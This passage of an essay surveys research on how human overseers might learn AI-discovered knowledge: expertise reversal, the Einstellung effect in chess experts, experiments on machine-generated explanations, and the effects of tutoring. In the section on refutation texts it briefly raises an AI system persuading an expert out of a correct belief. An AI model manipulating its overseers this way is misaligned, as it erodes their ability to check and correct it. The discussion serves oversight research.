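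It's also possible that no one knows which steps in a machine's solution matter. In the network lesson, counting the remaining moves is an obvious step to leave blank, because people are likely to get it wrong. A machine's solution might mix one essential move with others that could come in any order or that contribute nothing. Researchers can sometimes tell which steps matter by removing or changing one and seeing whether the solution still works. Until they do, dividing the solution into subgoals is risky. Catrambone found that the wording of the labels hardly mattered, which suggests that people will look for a reason behind any grouping, and they may find one even if the grouping is wrong.

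Flawed solutions are easier to obtain, since researchers could use the inferior lines from AlphaZero's search. But Alemdag and colleagues found that flawed solutions help more when someone explains the error, and AlphaZero's evaluation can show that a line is worse without showing which idea the player has misunderstood.

Self-explanation has a similar weakness. A teacher can correct a student who explains a step of algebra wrongly. With superhuman material, though, a grandmaster's explanation of AlphaZero's move might convince every other grandmaster and still be wrong. The explanation can be tested only if it predicts something. For instance, someone who thinks the machine crosses because the far side gives more reward should expect it to cross with three moves left. If it stays, the explanation was incomplete.

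## Does an expert learn a new idea as a novice does?

Most of the evidence for worked examples comes from learners who knew little about the topic. As people learn more, the advantage of studying solutions often shrinks and sometimes reverses. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) named this pattern, in which guidance that helps people with little prior knowledge can stop helping, or hinder, those with more.

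It isn't obvious whether an overseer should be taught as an expert or a novice. A number theorist reading a proof of the Riemann hypothesis may have decades of knowledge about prime numbers but none about the step that makes the proof work. Their experience is a reason to give them a brief outline, but their unfamiliarity with that step is a reason to give them a detailed lesson.

### The original experiments

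Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, reviews experiments run with Chandler and Sweller that trained the same people over several weeks and compared teaching methods during the training. In the 1998 experiment, trainees studied electrical wiring diagrams with or without explanations written into them. Beginners did far better with the explanations, by 1.67 standard deviations on a test of operation and troubleshooting and by 1.89 on a fault-finding test. After intensive training, the trainees with bare diagrams did better, by 0.44 and 0.88, and found their material easier.

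Spoken explanations of an animated diagram showed the same reversal, from an advantage of 1.18 to a disadvantage of 0.62. Results for worked examples were less consistent. For programming relay circuits, their advantage over solving problems fell from 0.90 to 0.23 but did not reverse. In another experiment, trainees began with some knowledge of the topic and, after more training, learned complex tasks better by solving problems. These differences are large, but the beginners' results in the wiring study came from only 17 people, so the exact figures are unreliable.

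In the expertise reversal effect, the ranking of teaching methods reverses between novices and experts. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out that experts usually still outperform novices, whichever method they get.

### Why would extra help hurt?

Kalyuga attributes this to redundancy. Someone who already understands a circuit may find it hard to ignore the text beside it. They read the text and match it against what they know, which takes up working memory they could have used for something new.

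In one experiment, researchers gave school students and Shakespeare experts a speech from *Othello*, either on its own or with a modern English explanation under each line. The students, who didn't know the play, understood the speech better with the explanations, while the experts understood it less well. According to the Chartered College of Teaching, the experts couldn't avoid checking the explanations against their own interpretations, which distracted them from the text.

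The 22 experts were actors, directors, teachers and academics who had all recently worked with the play, so they were already experts on the passage in the lesson. An overseer studying AI-discovered knowledge is not already an expert on it. Overseers also ought to do the kind of checking that lowered the experts' scores. A lesson that made an AI's explanation as easy as possible to absorb might also make it easier to accept without question.

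A rival explanation is that detailed help demotivates knowledgeable people. The Chartered College describes a psychology course in which students kept learning journals. Prompts helped at first, but by the second half of the semester, students who received them learned no more than the others, were less motivated and put in less effort.

Rey and Buchwald (2011), in *The Expertise Reversal Effect*, tested both explanations with 104 students who were new to the topic and studied it for about 30 minutes. Extra text helped novices on tests of retention and transfer, and hurt the students who counted as experts. Differences in cognitive load, but not in overall motivation, could account for this. However, one part of the motivation measure, how likely students thought they were to succeed, partly overlapped with a measure of load, so the two explanations are hard to separate completely. Boredom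 may also matter more in a month-long course than in half an hour.

It's also possible that knowledgeable readers learn more from a text with gaps because they have to fill them. McNamara and colleagues found in 1996 that extra explanations in a science text helped readers who knew little, while readers who knew more did better with the sparser version on questions that required inference. (Both groups did better with the fuller text on questions about what it stated directly.) Kalyuga thinks redundancy could explain this result too.

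How to teach an overseer depends on which of these accounts is right. If redundancy is the problem, the teacher should cut what the overseer already knows, but if experts benefit from the effort of filling gaps, the teacher should leave some gaps on purpose. Leaving gaps would be risky with AI-discovered knowledge, because an expert might fill one with the conventional idea and never notice that the machine was doing something else.

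### Who counted as an expert?

A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod supports the overall pattern. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports that it combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies, with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support (effect size 0.505), while those with more prior knowledge did worse with it (−0.428).

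The reversal was larger among older learners and largest in higher education, though few studies covered primary schools. It was smaller in languages and the humanities. The effect might be even larger among professionals if the trend with age continues, but most of the evidence comes from students.

The "experts" in this research were often students who knew somewhat more than other students. In one experiment that Kalyuga reviews, researchers treated the high-school students in the upper half of pretest scores as more expert. In another, primary-school pupils learning to read a bus timetable counted as novices at first and as relative experts when they returned two weeks later. Kalyuga acknowledges this and defines expertise as fluent performance on a specific class of tasks, so that even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper.

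### Which side of the reversal is an overseer on?

Under the narrow definition, a grandmaster is a novice at a concept that only AlphaZero uses, because they have no schema for it. According to the theory, they should therefore need guidance on it as any novice would, however strong they are at chess.

But the lesson will also contain many things the grandmaster already knows, and explaining those would be redundant. Kalyuga writes that, ideally, people rely on their own knowledge for the familiar parts of a task and on direct guidance for the unfamiliar parts. So the amount of help should change from step to step. In the earlier example of nine inequalities, a specialist who recognises two of the three groups needs an explanation only of the last group and how it closes the loop.

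Some of the experiments in Kalyuga's review fit this answer. In a study of only 20 students, Clarke and colleagues taught mathematics through spreadsheets. Students who were new to spreadsheets learned more mathematics if they learned to use the software first. Those who already knew spreadsheets did somewhat better when they learned new spreadsheet skills and the mathematics together. The better order depended on whether students knew the tool, even though the lesson was meant to teach mathematics.

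Lee and colleagues gave middle-school students a simulation of how gases behave. When the lesson involved two quantities at a time, adding pictures to the numbers helped students with little science knowledge and hindered those with more. When it involved temperature, pressure and volume together, the pictures helped both groups. This suggests that knowledgeable people still benefit from support when an idea has enough interacting parts, as many AI discoveries probably do.

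Guiding only the new steps may not be enough, for two reasons. General expertise might help with those steps too, since an experienced mathematician knows how to test a claim on small cases and may prefer to do so alone. A new idea can also change what the familiar parts mean. In AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre, for example, a teacher who skipped the pawn's advance because it was familiar would leave out part of the idea.

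A randomised trial could settle much of this. Researchers would measure professionals' general skill and their knowledge of an AI-discovered concept, then randomly assign them to learn it with every step explained, with only the unfamiliar steps explained, or from examples alone. If knowledge of the specific concept matters more than general skill, even the strongest professionals should do better with explanations of the new steps than with examples alone. If general skill is enough, examples alone should work as well or better for them.

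Such a trial would need about 64 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.5 between two of the methods. Few fields could provide that many top experts, but the trial would need fewer if each expert learned several concepts, with a method randomly assigned to each concept.

### When the old idea gets in the way

What experts already know can also stop them from seeing something better, a problem novices don't face. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung effect*, from a German word for a mental set.

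Luchins showed in 1942 that practising one method can keep people from finding a simpler one. He gave people puzzles about measuring water in jugs. They solved five with the same long method, then got two that also had a much simpler solution, and over 80% kept using the long method. Only the simple method worked on the next puzzle, and 64% failed to solve it, compared with 5% of a group that had not practised the long method.

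Those people had practised for only a few minutes. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested experts, showing 34 strong chess players a position with two ways to win. One was a five-move "smothered mate", a famous pattern that every serious player learns. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed it then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that the famous pattern no longer worked.

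Everyone who saw the second version found the three-move win, so all of them could find it, but many missed it when the famous pattern was available. A second experiment asked different players for the best move in a range of positions, four of which were hard enough to show differences between the experts. In both experiments, the researchers also asked 12 other experts to predict the results.

| Players | First experiment: found the shorter win | Predicted | Second experiment: found the best move | Predicted |
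|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | not reported | 92% | 97% |
| International masters | 50% | 86% | 92% | 97% |
| Masters | 18% | 74% | 69% | 89% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 59% | 35% | 73% |

The second experiment reported one combined figure for grandmasters and international masters. To measure the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave weaker players the versions without the familiar solution. International masters distracted by the smothered mate did about as well as good club players without that distraction, 63% of whom found the shorter win. Overall, the familiar solution lowered experts' performance to that of players rated about 600 Elo points, or three standard deviations, lower.

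Laziness doesn't explain this. All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution, and those who failed looked for about as long as those who succeeded, typically under ten seconds. A later paper, *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010), reports that players' eyes kept returning to information that fitted their first idea, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives. An overseer who sincerely reports having considered other explanations may also have kept returning to evidence that fitted the first one.

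The third experiment is the closest to judging new cases. Twelve specialists in one line of play first saw a position where a standard plan works, then one where moving a single piece makes the plan fail. All twelve solved both. In the final position, the piece was still in the awkward place, but other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found the solution, and none of the seven weaker players did. Most players mentioned the plan but rejected it, much as some grandmasters had rejected AlphaZero's moves.

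Bilalić and colleagues conclude that people avoid inflexibility by gaining more expertise. Their results support this for ideas that strong players already know. But they attribute the results to the strongest players remembering the less familiar solution better, so that it comes to mind in the few seconds they spend looking. Nobody can remember an idea that an AI has just discovered. Grandmasters may still evaluate positions better, as they did in the third experiment, but they could lose part of the advantage that protected them in the other two.

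A change to the game itself may be a better comparison. Frensch and Sternberg had bridge players compete against a computer under altered rules. Experts still beat novices, but deep changes to the game's structure disrupted the experts more than the novices. Bilalić and colleagues object that nobody is an expert at a game with new rules. This is a fair criticism of the claim that expertise makes people rigid, but it also describes an overseer's situation quite well.

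Expertise may also affect what people remember about a case. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* notes that medical students sometimes recall specific cases better than experienced practitioners do. If experts remember the type of case but not its details, they could forget the one detail that made an AI's unusual decision correct.

### Adaptive experts and refuted beliefs

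Greater skill may not be the only protection. The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished *routine expertise*, fast and accurate performance on familiar kinds of problem, from *adaptive expertise*. Adaptive experts understand why their methods work, so they can change them when conditions change. *Adaptive Expertise Development during Work-Based Learning in Higher Education* (Groenier, Khaled and colleagues, 2025) defines adaptive expertise as the ability to respond successfully to altered situations and changing circumstances.

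The distinction matters when an organisation chooses overseers. A record of excellent routine decisions doesn't show that someone can revise a method. A long career may even have strengthened the habits that need revising, as it perhaps did for older Go professionals. The chess experiments can't separate the two kinds of expertise because their only measure of expertise was a player's rating.

When the obstacle is a particular belief, a teacher can address it directly. A *refutation text* states a common belief, says that it is wrong, and explains a better account. Students usually learn more from this than from reading only the correct account, probably because seeing both accounts together makes the conflict hard to miss. So although a lesson for experts may omit what they already know, it has to include the old belief for them to reject it.

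Experts' beliefs are rarely entirely wrong, though. The Go saying that the second line brings only defeat is good advice in most positions. A refutation written for professionals could quote the saying, show the game in which AlphaGo ignored it, and explain why that worked. It should then show a similar position where the saying holds. Otherwise, a player might replace one overgeneral rule with another.

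In a classroom, a teacher who refutes a belief knows that it is false. An AI system could use refutation to talk an expert out of a correct belief, and the text might be just as persuasive. A refutation written for an overseer should therefore include a case where the old belief and the new idea predict different results, and where the overseer can check which is right without asking the AI.

### Finding out what each person needs

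To guide only the unfamiliar steps, a teacher has to know which steps are unfamiliar to each learner. Fully testing each person on every concept would take too long, so Kalyuga and Sweller developed quick tests. In the *first-step* test, learners see a problem briefly and write down their first step towards solving it. For $3x + 5 = 20$, a beginner might write $3x = 20 - 5$, while someone fluent might go straight to $x = 5$. The number of steps a person skips indicates how much of the procedure they have stored as one unit.

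Scores on these tests correlated at up to 0.92 with scores on traditional tests, and the tests took as little as a fifth of the time. In another version, learners see possible steps, some of them wrong, and quickly judge each one. This version works better when a problem has several good solutions. Its results correlated with researchers' observations of the same students solving problems, at 0.71 in mechanics and 0.75 in graph problems.

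Kalyuga and Sweller then used first-step tests to control a computer lesson on algebra. Students started with as much help as their results suggested they needed, and moved on to problems with fewer worked steps only after passing another quick test. They gained more knowledge than students whose lessons did not adapt, with effect sizes of 0.46 and 0.55 in two experiments. The students were in high school and were learning material with known answers.

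A quick test of an overseer has to allow for Einstellung, because a fast, fluent answer might come from the old idea. The paired positions in the chess experiments suggest a solution. For each concept, the overseer would try one problem where the conventional answer is available but inferior, and a similar one where it no longer works. Nobody has tried this as a teaching method, but the results could guide the next lesson:

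| Conventional answer available | Conventional answer removed | Sensible next lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the new idea | Finds the new idea | Harder cases, with little or no explanation |
| Misses it | Finds it | Comparisons between the old idea and the new one |
| Misses it | Misses it | A worked example that explains the unfamiliar steps |

With only two problems, a lucky guess could put someone in the wrong row, so each concept would need several pairs of problems. The conventional answer should also be the best one in some problems. Otherwise an overseer could pass by choosing the strange-looking option every time.

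Experts might prefer to decide which parts to skip. Kalyuga reports that giving learners this control has more often harmed learning than helped it, but that it can work for people who know enough about the task. An expert in the field may feel qualified to choose while knowing nothing about the new idea. The 12 chess experts who predicted their colleagues' results expected most candidate masters to find the shorter win, but none did. The test could narrow the choice to a few suitable lessons, and the learner could then pick among them. In a pilot study of dietetics training, Corbalan and colleagues found that learners who chose this way scored slightly higher than those whose lessons the computer chose (effect size 0.25).

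## When does a machine's explanation help, and when does it harm?

Too much explanation can hinder people who already know a subject. It can also hinder beginners if it contains more than they can hold in mind. The best evidence for this comes from a small group of computer scientists and psychologists who have a machine learn a rule and explain it to people, then compare those people with others who saw only examples.

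### Three standards for a learning machine

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A *weak* learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A *strong* learner also states what it has learned in symbols a person could read, such as logical rules. An *ultra-strong* learner can also teach people what it has learned, so they perform better than people who studied the same data alone. AlphaZero by itself meets only the weak standard, because it outputs moves and not rules.

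According to Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, nobody had documented a test of the third standard in the 30 years since Michie proposed it, mainly because researchers had no agreed way to measure whether a person understood a rule. Their answer was to copy the reading tests that schools give children. People study the rule briefly and then answer questions about new cases. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, later wrote the comparison as a subtraction:

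$$E_{ex} = C_{ex} - C$$

$C_{ex}$ is the average accuracy of people who studied the machine's explanation, and $C$ is the average accuracy of people who studied only examples. If the first group gets 70% of new cases right and the second gets 60%, the explanation raised accuracy by ten percentage points. The explanation did harm if $C_{ex}$ is lower than $C$.

The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero saw its solutions with no explanation, so they would be the comparison group in a test of ultra-strong learning. To show ultra-strong learning in chess, researchers would have to add an explanation and find a further gain.

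### A rule that students could apply but not find

The machines in these experiments use *inductive logic programming*. The program starts with background facts and a set of examples marked true or false. It searches for short rules that imply all the true examples and none of the false ones. For instance, it can learn from a family tree that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Y.

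Muggleton and colleagues disguised this rule as made-up chemistry, replacing the people with two-letter codes. They tested 43 cognitive science undergraduates who already knew some logic programming. They randomly assigned 22 students to work out the rule from examples. Only one succeeded, and the researchers excluded that student from the scores. The other 21 in this group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases, then 5.24 on a similar test after seeing the machine's rule. The second group, also 21 students, did an unrelated task before studying the rule and averaged 4.33.

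The fairest comparison is between 4.33 and the unaided score, since neither group had taken the test before. Including the successful student raises the unaided average only to 2.0, so the exclusion makes little difference. But the unaided students were easy to beat. Five of the seven questions were true-or-false, and guessing would get 2.5 of those right on average. Many of them had probably given up or settled on a wrong rule.

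The experiment shows that people can apply a rule they could not have found, at least when it's as short as this one. A companion experiment with 78 students suggests that recognising the rule also helps. Students who gave the disguised grandparent rule its correct everyday name scored 6.56 out of 7, against 5.04 for those who named it wrongly. For the harder rule "ancestor", the scores were 5.75 and 3.08. Telling students to think of a name before they answered did not help, so a correct name may be a sign of understanding more than a cause of it. Any such help would be missing for a concept that an AI has just discovered, because it has no everyday name yet.

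### An explanation that made people worse

Ai and colleagues then looked for explanations that do harm. They first tested university students, German middle-school pupils and online workers on noughts and crosses, but found no consistent effect. The adults already knew the game, and the pupils seemed overwhelmed.

The researchers therefore disguised the game. In the *Island Game*, two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. This is noughts and crosses with the lines hidden. A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning it. The rules use the idea of a *pair*, which is two parts of a winning set with the third still free.

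Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then tried new versions of the first 15. Everyone saw the correct answers during training, but only one group also saw explanations, in words and pictures, of why a move was right or wrong. The main analysis covered 58 online workers with middling initial scores, 29 in each group.

| Position | The machine's rule | Effect of the explanation |
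|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a winning set | No significant difference |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs while the opponent has none | Better than examples alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, so that after the opponent blocks it you can make two | Worse than examples alone (p = 0.005) |

The *p* in the table is the chance of a difference at least that large if the explanation had no effect. Researchers usually require a *p* below 0.05, but making three comparisons raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. A simple correction divides the threshold by three, to about 0.017. The harm meets this stricter threshold and the benefit doesn't, so the evidence that a bad explanation hurts is somewhat stronger here than the evidence that a good one helps.

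Ai and colleagues think the three-move explanation did harm because people learned only part of it. None of the 30 participants who wrote down their strategies described the three-move rule well. A player who remembers only "make a pair" will make one even where the opponent's block ruins the plan, whereas a player with no rule has to look at the position. For the same reason, an overseer who has half-learned an AI's method could be worse off than one who never studied it.

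### The cognitive window

To explain these results, Ai and colleagues proposed a *cognitive window*, the range of complexity within which people learn better with a machine's explanation than on their own. An explanation can fall outside this window in two ways.

It can be too big to learn. A learner who is trying to pin down a rule has to pick it out from all the rules of similar size, and the number of those grows very quickly. If $|S|$ is the number of possible rules and $B$ is the most that a group of people can search, then

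$$E_{ex} < 0 \quad \text{if} \quad |S| > B, \qquad \text{where } B = m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

In this formula, $n$ is the largest number of clauses (separate if-then statements) that everyone in the group can take in. There are $m$ templates for a clause and $p$ basic concepts to fill them with, and each clause has at most $j$ conditions. In the Island Game, $m$ is 4 and both $p$ and $j$ are 2, so each extra clause multiplies the possibilities by 32. Two clauses allow 1,024 possibilities and four allow about a million. The three-move rule takes seven clauses when written out in full, and seven clauses allow about 34 billion possibilities.

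An explanation can also fail to save any work:

$$E_{ex} \le 0 \quad \text{if} \quad \mathrm{Cog}(\text{rule}, x) \ge \mathrm{CogP}(x)$$

$\mathrm{Cog}$ counts the symbols a person would have to process to apply the rule to a problem $x$. $\mathrm{CogP}$ is the same count for solving the problem with as few basic concepts as possible. The rule for winning in one move is to look for a winning move, which people would do anyway, so the explanation doesn't help them. The two-move rule takes less processing than the alternative because a player can count pairs instead of imagining each reply.

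The window fits the three results, but it has not been independently tested. Ai and colleagues estimated how many clauses people could manage (two for the online workers, four for a small group of students) from what participants wrote, then used those estimates to explain why the three-move rule did harm in the same experiment. The formulas also predict only when an explanation should fail, so one inside the window may still not help. People don't actually search a million rules, so the counts are best for comparing explanations that differ greatly, like the counts of interacting elements in cognitive load theory.

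### Teaching the parts first

If a rule is too long to learn at once, a teacher could start with one of its parts. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tried this with *merge sort*, an efficient way of putting things in order. Merging combines two ordered rows into one by repeatedly taking the smaller of the first items left in each row. Merge sort begins with single items, merges them into ordered pairs, merges the pairs into fours, and continues until one row remains.

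Participants arranged fruit by weight, using a balance scale that compared two pieces at a time. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average. Half learned to merge before they practised sorting, and half did the reverse. Within each half, some people saw explanations based on a machine's rules for merging, but nobody saw an explanation of sorting.

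People who learned merging first sorted better (p = 0.001). Ai and colleagues attribute this to needing a shorter rule for sorting, with three clauses instead of five, once someone has "merge" as a concept. On their rough measure, that reduces the possibilities from 7,776 to 512. Timing may also have contributed, because the merge-first groups went straight from practising sorting to the sorting test, while the others had a lesson on merging in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have remembered recent material better.

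The explanations had no significant effect on scores for merging or sorting. The window's second condition predicts this, because the machine's rule for merging was about the simplest way to merge.

The explanations may still have changed how people sorted. The researchers compared each person's weighings with 24 versions of known sorting methods. In the merge-first group without explanations, the number of people who used something like merge sort at least once rose from 2 of 20 in practice to 9 of 20 in the test. In the merge-first group with explanations, more people took up something like quick sort, another efficient method, which splits the items into those lighter and heavier than a chosen one. Several people therefore came close to an algorithm nobody had shown them, and the group without explanations came closest to the machine's algorithm. But merge sort accounted for only about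 10% of that group's attempts in the test and did not score significantly better than their other methods.

### Halving the suspects

The most recent experiment in this line teaches people to find a fault. Suppose exactly one of eight components is broken, and each is equally likely to be the broken one. The tester chooses how to divide the components into two groups, and a test shows which group contains the fault.

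One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding one culprit among eight takes three bits, because three such answers can distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 possibilities. If a share $q$ of the suspects is in one group, a test gives on average

$$H(q) = q\log_2\frac{1}{q} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1}{1-q}$$

A test that splits the suspects 4 and 4 gives exactly one bit. With a 7 and 1 split, the tester finds the culprit immediately one time in eight, which is worth three bits. The other seven times, the test clears only one component, which is worth about 0.19 bits. The average is

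$$\tfrac{1}{8}\times 3 + \tfrac{7}{8}\times 0.19 \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}$$

so the lopsided test gives little more than half as much information. Someone who always halves the suspects needs three tests. Someone who starts with the 7 and 1 split and then chooses perfectly needs 3.5 on average and sometimes four. Checking components one at a time takes about 4.4 on average and can take seven.

The rule is therefore to choose the test that divides the suspects most evenly. It's short enough to remember, but it works only if the suspects are equally likely. Suppose one component causes half of all faults and the other seven cause the rest in equal shares. Testing that component alone gives one bit of information, while testing it in a group with three others gives only about 0.86. A person who had learned the rule without the condition would choose the group test.

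### Explanations written by AI

In the earlier experiments, researchers turned the machine's rules into words by hand, which takes expert effort for every new subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do it. An inductive logic program learned the halving strategy from example circuits. Two coding models, Qwen2.5 Coder and StarCoder V2, described its rules in plain English, and a third model condensed those descriptions into an explanation. Three AI judges scored the explanations. The researchers read the top quarter and picked one for each of three lessons, rejecting any they found to be wrong. DeepSeek R1 wrote two of the chosen explanations and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the other.

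The lessons taught people to find which components feed only one lightbulb, work out which ones a test would clear, and choose the test that splits them most evenly. The researchers recruited 150 people online and dropped six who took very long over each question. Of the 144 left, 40 learned from examples with feedback, 62 also saw the AI-written explanations, and 42 saw short explanations by human experts instead. Everyone then answered 15 questions by choosing a first test, with five questions each on circuits, finding a blockage in water pipes, and finding a number in an ordered list. Each answer was scored by how much information the chosen test would give, as a share of the most that any available test would give. For example, choosing a 7 and 1 split when a 4 and 4 split was possible would have scored 0.54.

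Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference on any of the three subjects (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists), so the system failed by Michie's standard. The researchers had *preregistered* these tests, meaning that they committed to them before collecting the data.

In a further exploratory analysis, they divided participants by how well they did on their first question, which put 56 people in the stronger half. In that half, those who got expert-written explanations did much better on circuits than those who got only examples (effect size 1.08) and better than those who got AI-written explanations (0.97). The AI-written explanations were no better than examples alone.

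An effect size above 1 would be remarkable for a few sentences of text, and this one is probably an overestimate. If the stronger half divided in proportion to the original groups, only about 16 people had expert-written explanations and 16 had none. With groups that small, a difference has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so significant differences tend to be overestimates. The researchers also found benefits on lists among strong starters who read slowly, and possibly on the harder pipe questions among those who read quickly. It's hard to explain why the benefit would switch from slow readers to quick ones, and such patterns are easy to find when many subgroups are tested. The result justifies another experiment with strong starters, but it is too weak to base a training programme on.

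Ai and colleagues blame the length of the AI-written text. For the last lesson, the expert used 38 words to tell the reader to note the sizes of the two groups for each test and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The AI-written version takes about 300 words to give the same advice, and the reader first has to learn four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator".

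But the texts may also have differed in accuracy. In the second lesson, the AI-written explanation describes one group of components as possibly faulty whatever the test result. According to the study's own instructions, a dark bulb means that everything before the test point works, including some components in that group. The experiment therefore can't show that shortening the AI's text would have been enough.

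### What AI judges reward

The AI judges' scores had not predicted this failure. The judges scored the AI-written explanations above those a model wrote without help from the coding models. They also rated AI-written explanations of the Island Game and of merging above the ones researchers had written by hand for the earlier studies, including the text that had helped people win in two moves. The judges used the experts' circuit explanations as reference answers, and Ai and colleagues report no scores for those. In one case the judges gave 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 to an explanation whose method was wrong for many circuits.

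The instructions partly account for this. The researchers had asked for clear and concise explanations, but the judges' criteria also included depth, creativity and level of detail, which all favour a longer text. The three judges were OpenAI's o3-mini and the two models that had written the final explanations. All the models came out between early 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones might be better at writing and judging explanations, but no later study seems to have repeated the test with human learners.

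Newer judges do well on narrower questions. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gave them explanations of why a system had refused a request and asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. The best judge, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.97 at telling explanations that would work from ones that wouldn't, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. It scored 0.89 when asked only about overall quality. A smaller model scored 0.67 on the original question. So it helps to ask a judge about a specific consequence, but this test measured whether advice was correct, not whether anyone learned from it.

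Other work also suggests that judges are least dependable about length. In a small study of explanations for software failures, *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), AI judges mostly agreed with people about whether a text identified the cause and said what to do about it. They agreed less about whether it was brief enough, and people also agreed less with one another about this. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) found an AI judge less discerning than expert teachers when both assessed lesson activities.

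Asking people to rate explanations would not necessarily solve the problem. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), explanation length correlated with ratings from both people (0.46) and AI judges (0.51). Readers may reasonably value detail, or take it as a sign of care, without being able to do any more after reading it. An overseer's high rating of an AI's explanation is therefore weak evidence that they learned from it.

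### From small rules to superhuman ones

King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that machines that automate research could investigate systems too complicated for people to study unaided. The experiments so far have not come close to testing explanations of such findings. The participants were mostly students and online workers who studied for an hour or less. The rules were short, and people had known all of them long before the machines learned them. Some participants could find them without help, as one student did with the chemistry rule.

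It isn't clear whether explanations would help more or less with superhuman material. People who can't find an idea alone have more to gain from being told it, and the largest benefit in these studies came from the rule that almost nobody found. But an idea that no expert has found may well need a longer rule than "make two pairs", and the longest rule in the Island Game did harm. The idea may also have no short rule at all. AlphaZero's chess concepts are lists of weights, and Go professionals improved by studying variations with no stated rule.

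Experts might have a wider window. MIPlain's two-move rule was short because the researchers had given the program the concept of a pair and taught it to the participants. An earlier program lacked that concept, so its rule for the same strategy had to look ahead through the opponent's replies. A specialist has thousands of such concepts, so a rule that would overwhelm an online worker could take up two or three chunks for the specialist. Specialists could also spend weeks on the rule, take notes and ask questions, which no participant in these experiments could do. Expertise would help only if the machine's rule used concepts the specialist had, and nobody has measured where the window lies for experts in any field.

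## What does a tutor add, and can the AI be the tutor?

Participants in the experiments on machine explanations read a fixed text. They couldn't ask about a step that puzzled them, and nobody adjusted the lesson to their mistakes. A tutor can answer questions and adjust the lesson, and language models have made tutoring cheap. The AI that made a discovery is the obvious tutor for it, but it is also the system the overseer has to judge.

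### Two standard deviations, or a third of one?

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom wrote that tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the 98th percentile. He based this on small randomised experiments by two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Paul von Hippel re-examined them forty years later in Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*. Pupils in the experiments spent three weeks learning probability or map-making, either in an ordinary class or with a tutor, and the tutored pupils finished about two standard deviations ahead.

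Tutoring itself produced only about half of that gain. After each unit, tutored pupils who did badly on a quiz got corrections and a second quiz. Pupils in the ordinary class got neither. Another group, taught in a class but given corrections and retests, finished 1.1 standard deviations ahead of the ordinary class. That leaves about 0.9 for the tutors, who had special training.

The tests also covered only the topic of the lessons. A 1982 meta-analysis found that tutoring had an average effect of 0.84 on narrow tests written by the researchers themselves and 0.27 on broad standardised ones. Its overall average was 0.33. A 2020 meta-analysis of 96 randomised studies found 0.37, and none of the 96 reached two standard deviations. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, put the usual effect at roughly 0.3. (Oreopoulos co-wrote the 2020 analysis.)

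An overseer who has to learn one new method in some ways resembles the pupils who took the narrow tests, so the larger figures may be more relevant. But those pupils were learning an easy topic from scratch, which makes large gains easier to achieve.

Software can do nearly as well as a human tutor if it gives feedback and hints after each step of a student's work. In a 2011 review, the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn compared human tutors, this *step-based* software, and *answer-based* software, which responds only to a student's final answer. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, he found average effect sizes of 0.79 for human tutors, 0.76 for step-based software and 0.31 for answer-based software, all compared with no tutoring.

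A student who learns only that the final answer is wrong has to search the whole chain of reasoning for the mistake, so feedback on each step should help. Interaction more frequent than that apparently adds nothing. Slides by VanLehn (2012) give an average effect size of only 0.40 for software that also asks about the reasoning behind each step, although that figure comes from 26 comparisons.

### What good tutors do

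VanLehn reports in *What Do Human Tutors Do?* that tutors rarely work out what a student wrongly believes and then correct it. Tutors usually know which pieces of correct knowledge a student lacks, and they teach better when someone gives them that information. But they seldom ask questions that would reveal a misconception, and detailed information about a student's misconceptions typically doesn't improve their teaching. In one study, tutors who worked with the same student for a long time were no more effective than tutors who rotated.

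Students don't ask many questions either. In 28 hours of typed tutoring, medical students on a demanding course averaged about 3.3 substantial questions an hour.

VanLehn attributes the benefit of tutoring to more ordinary things: tutors keep students working, notice errors, and adjust how much help they give. Expert tutors leave as much of the reasoning as possible to the student, while novices tend to lecture and sometimes prompt so much that students make fewer mistakes and learn less. In one experiment, students learned just as much when researchers stopped tutors from explaining or giving feedback and encouraged them to prompt instead.

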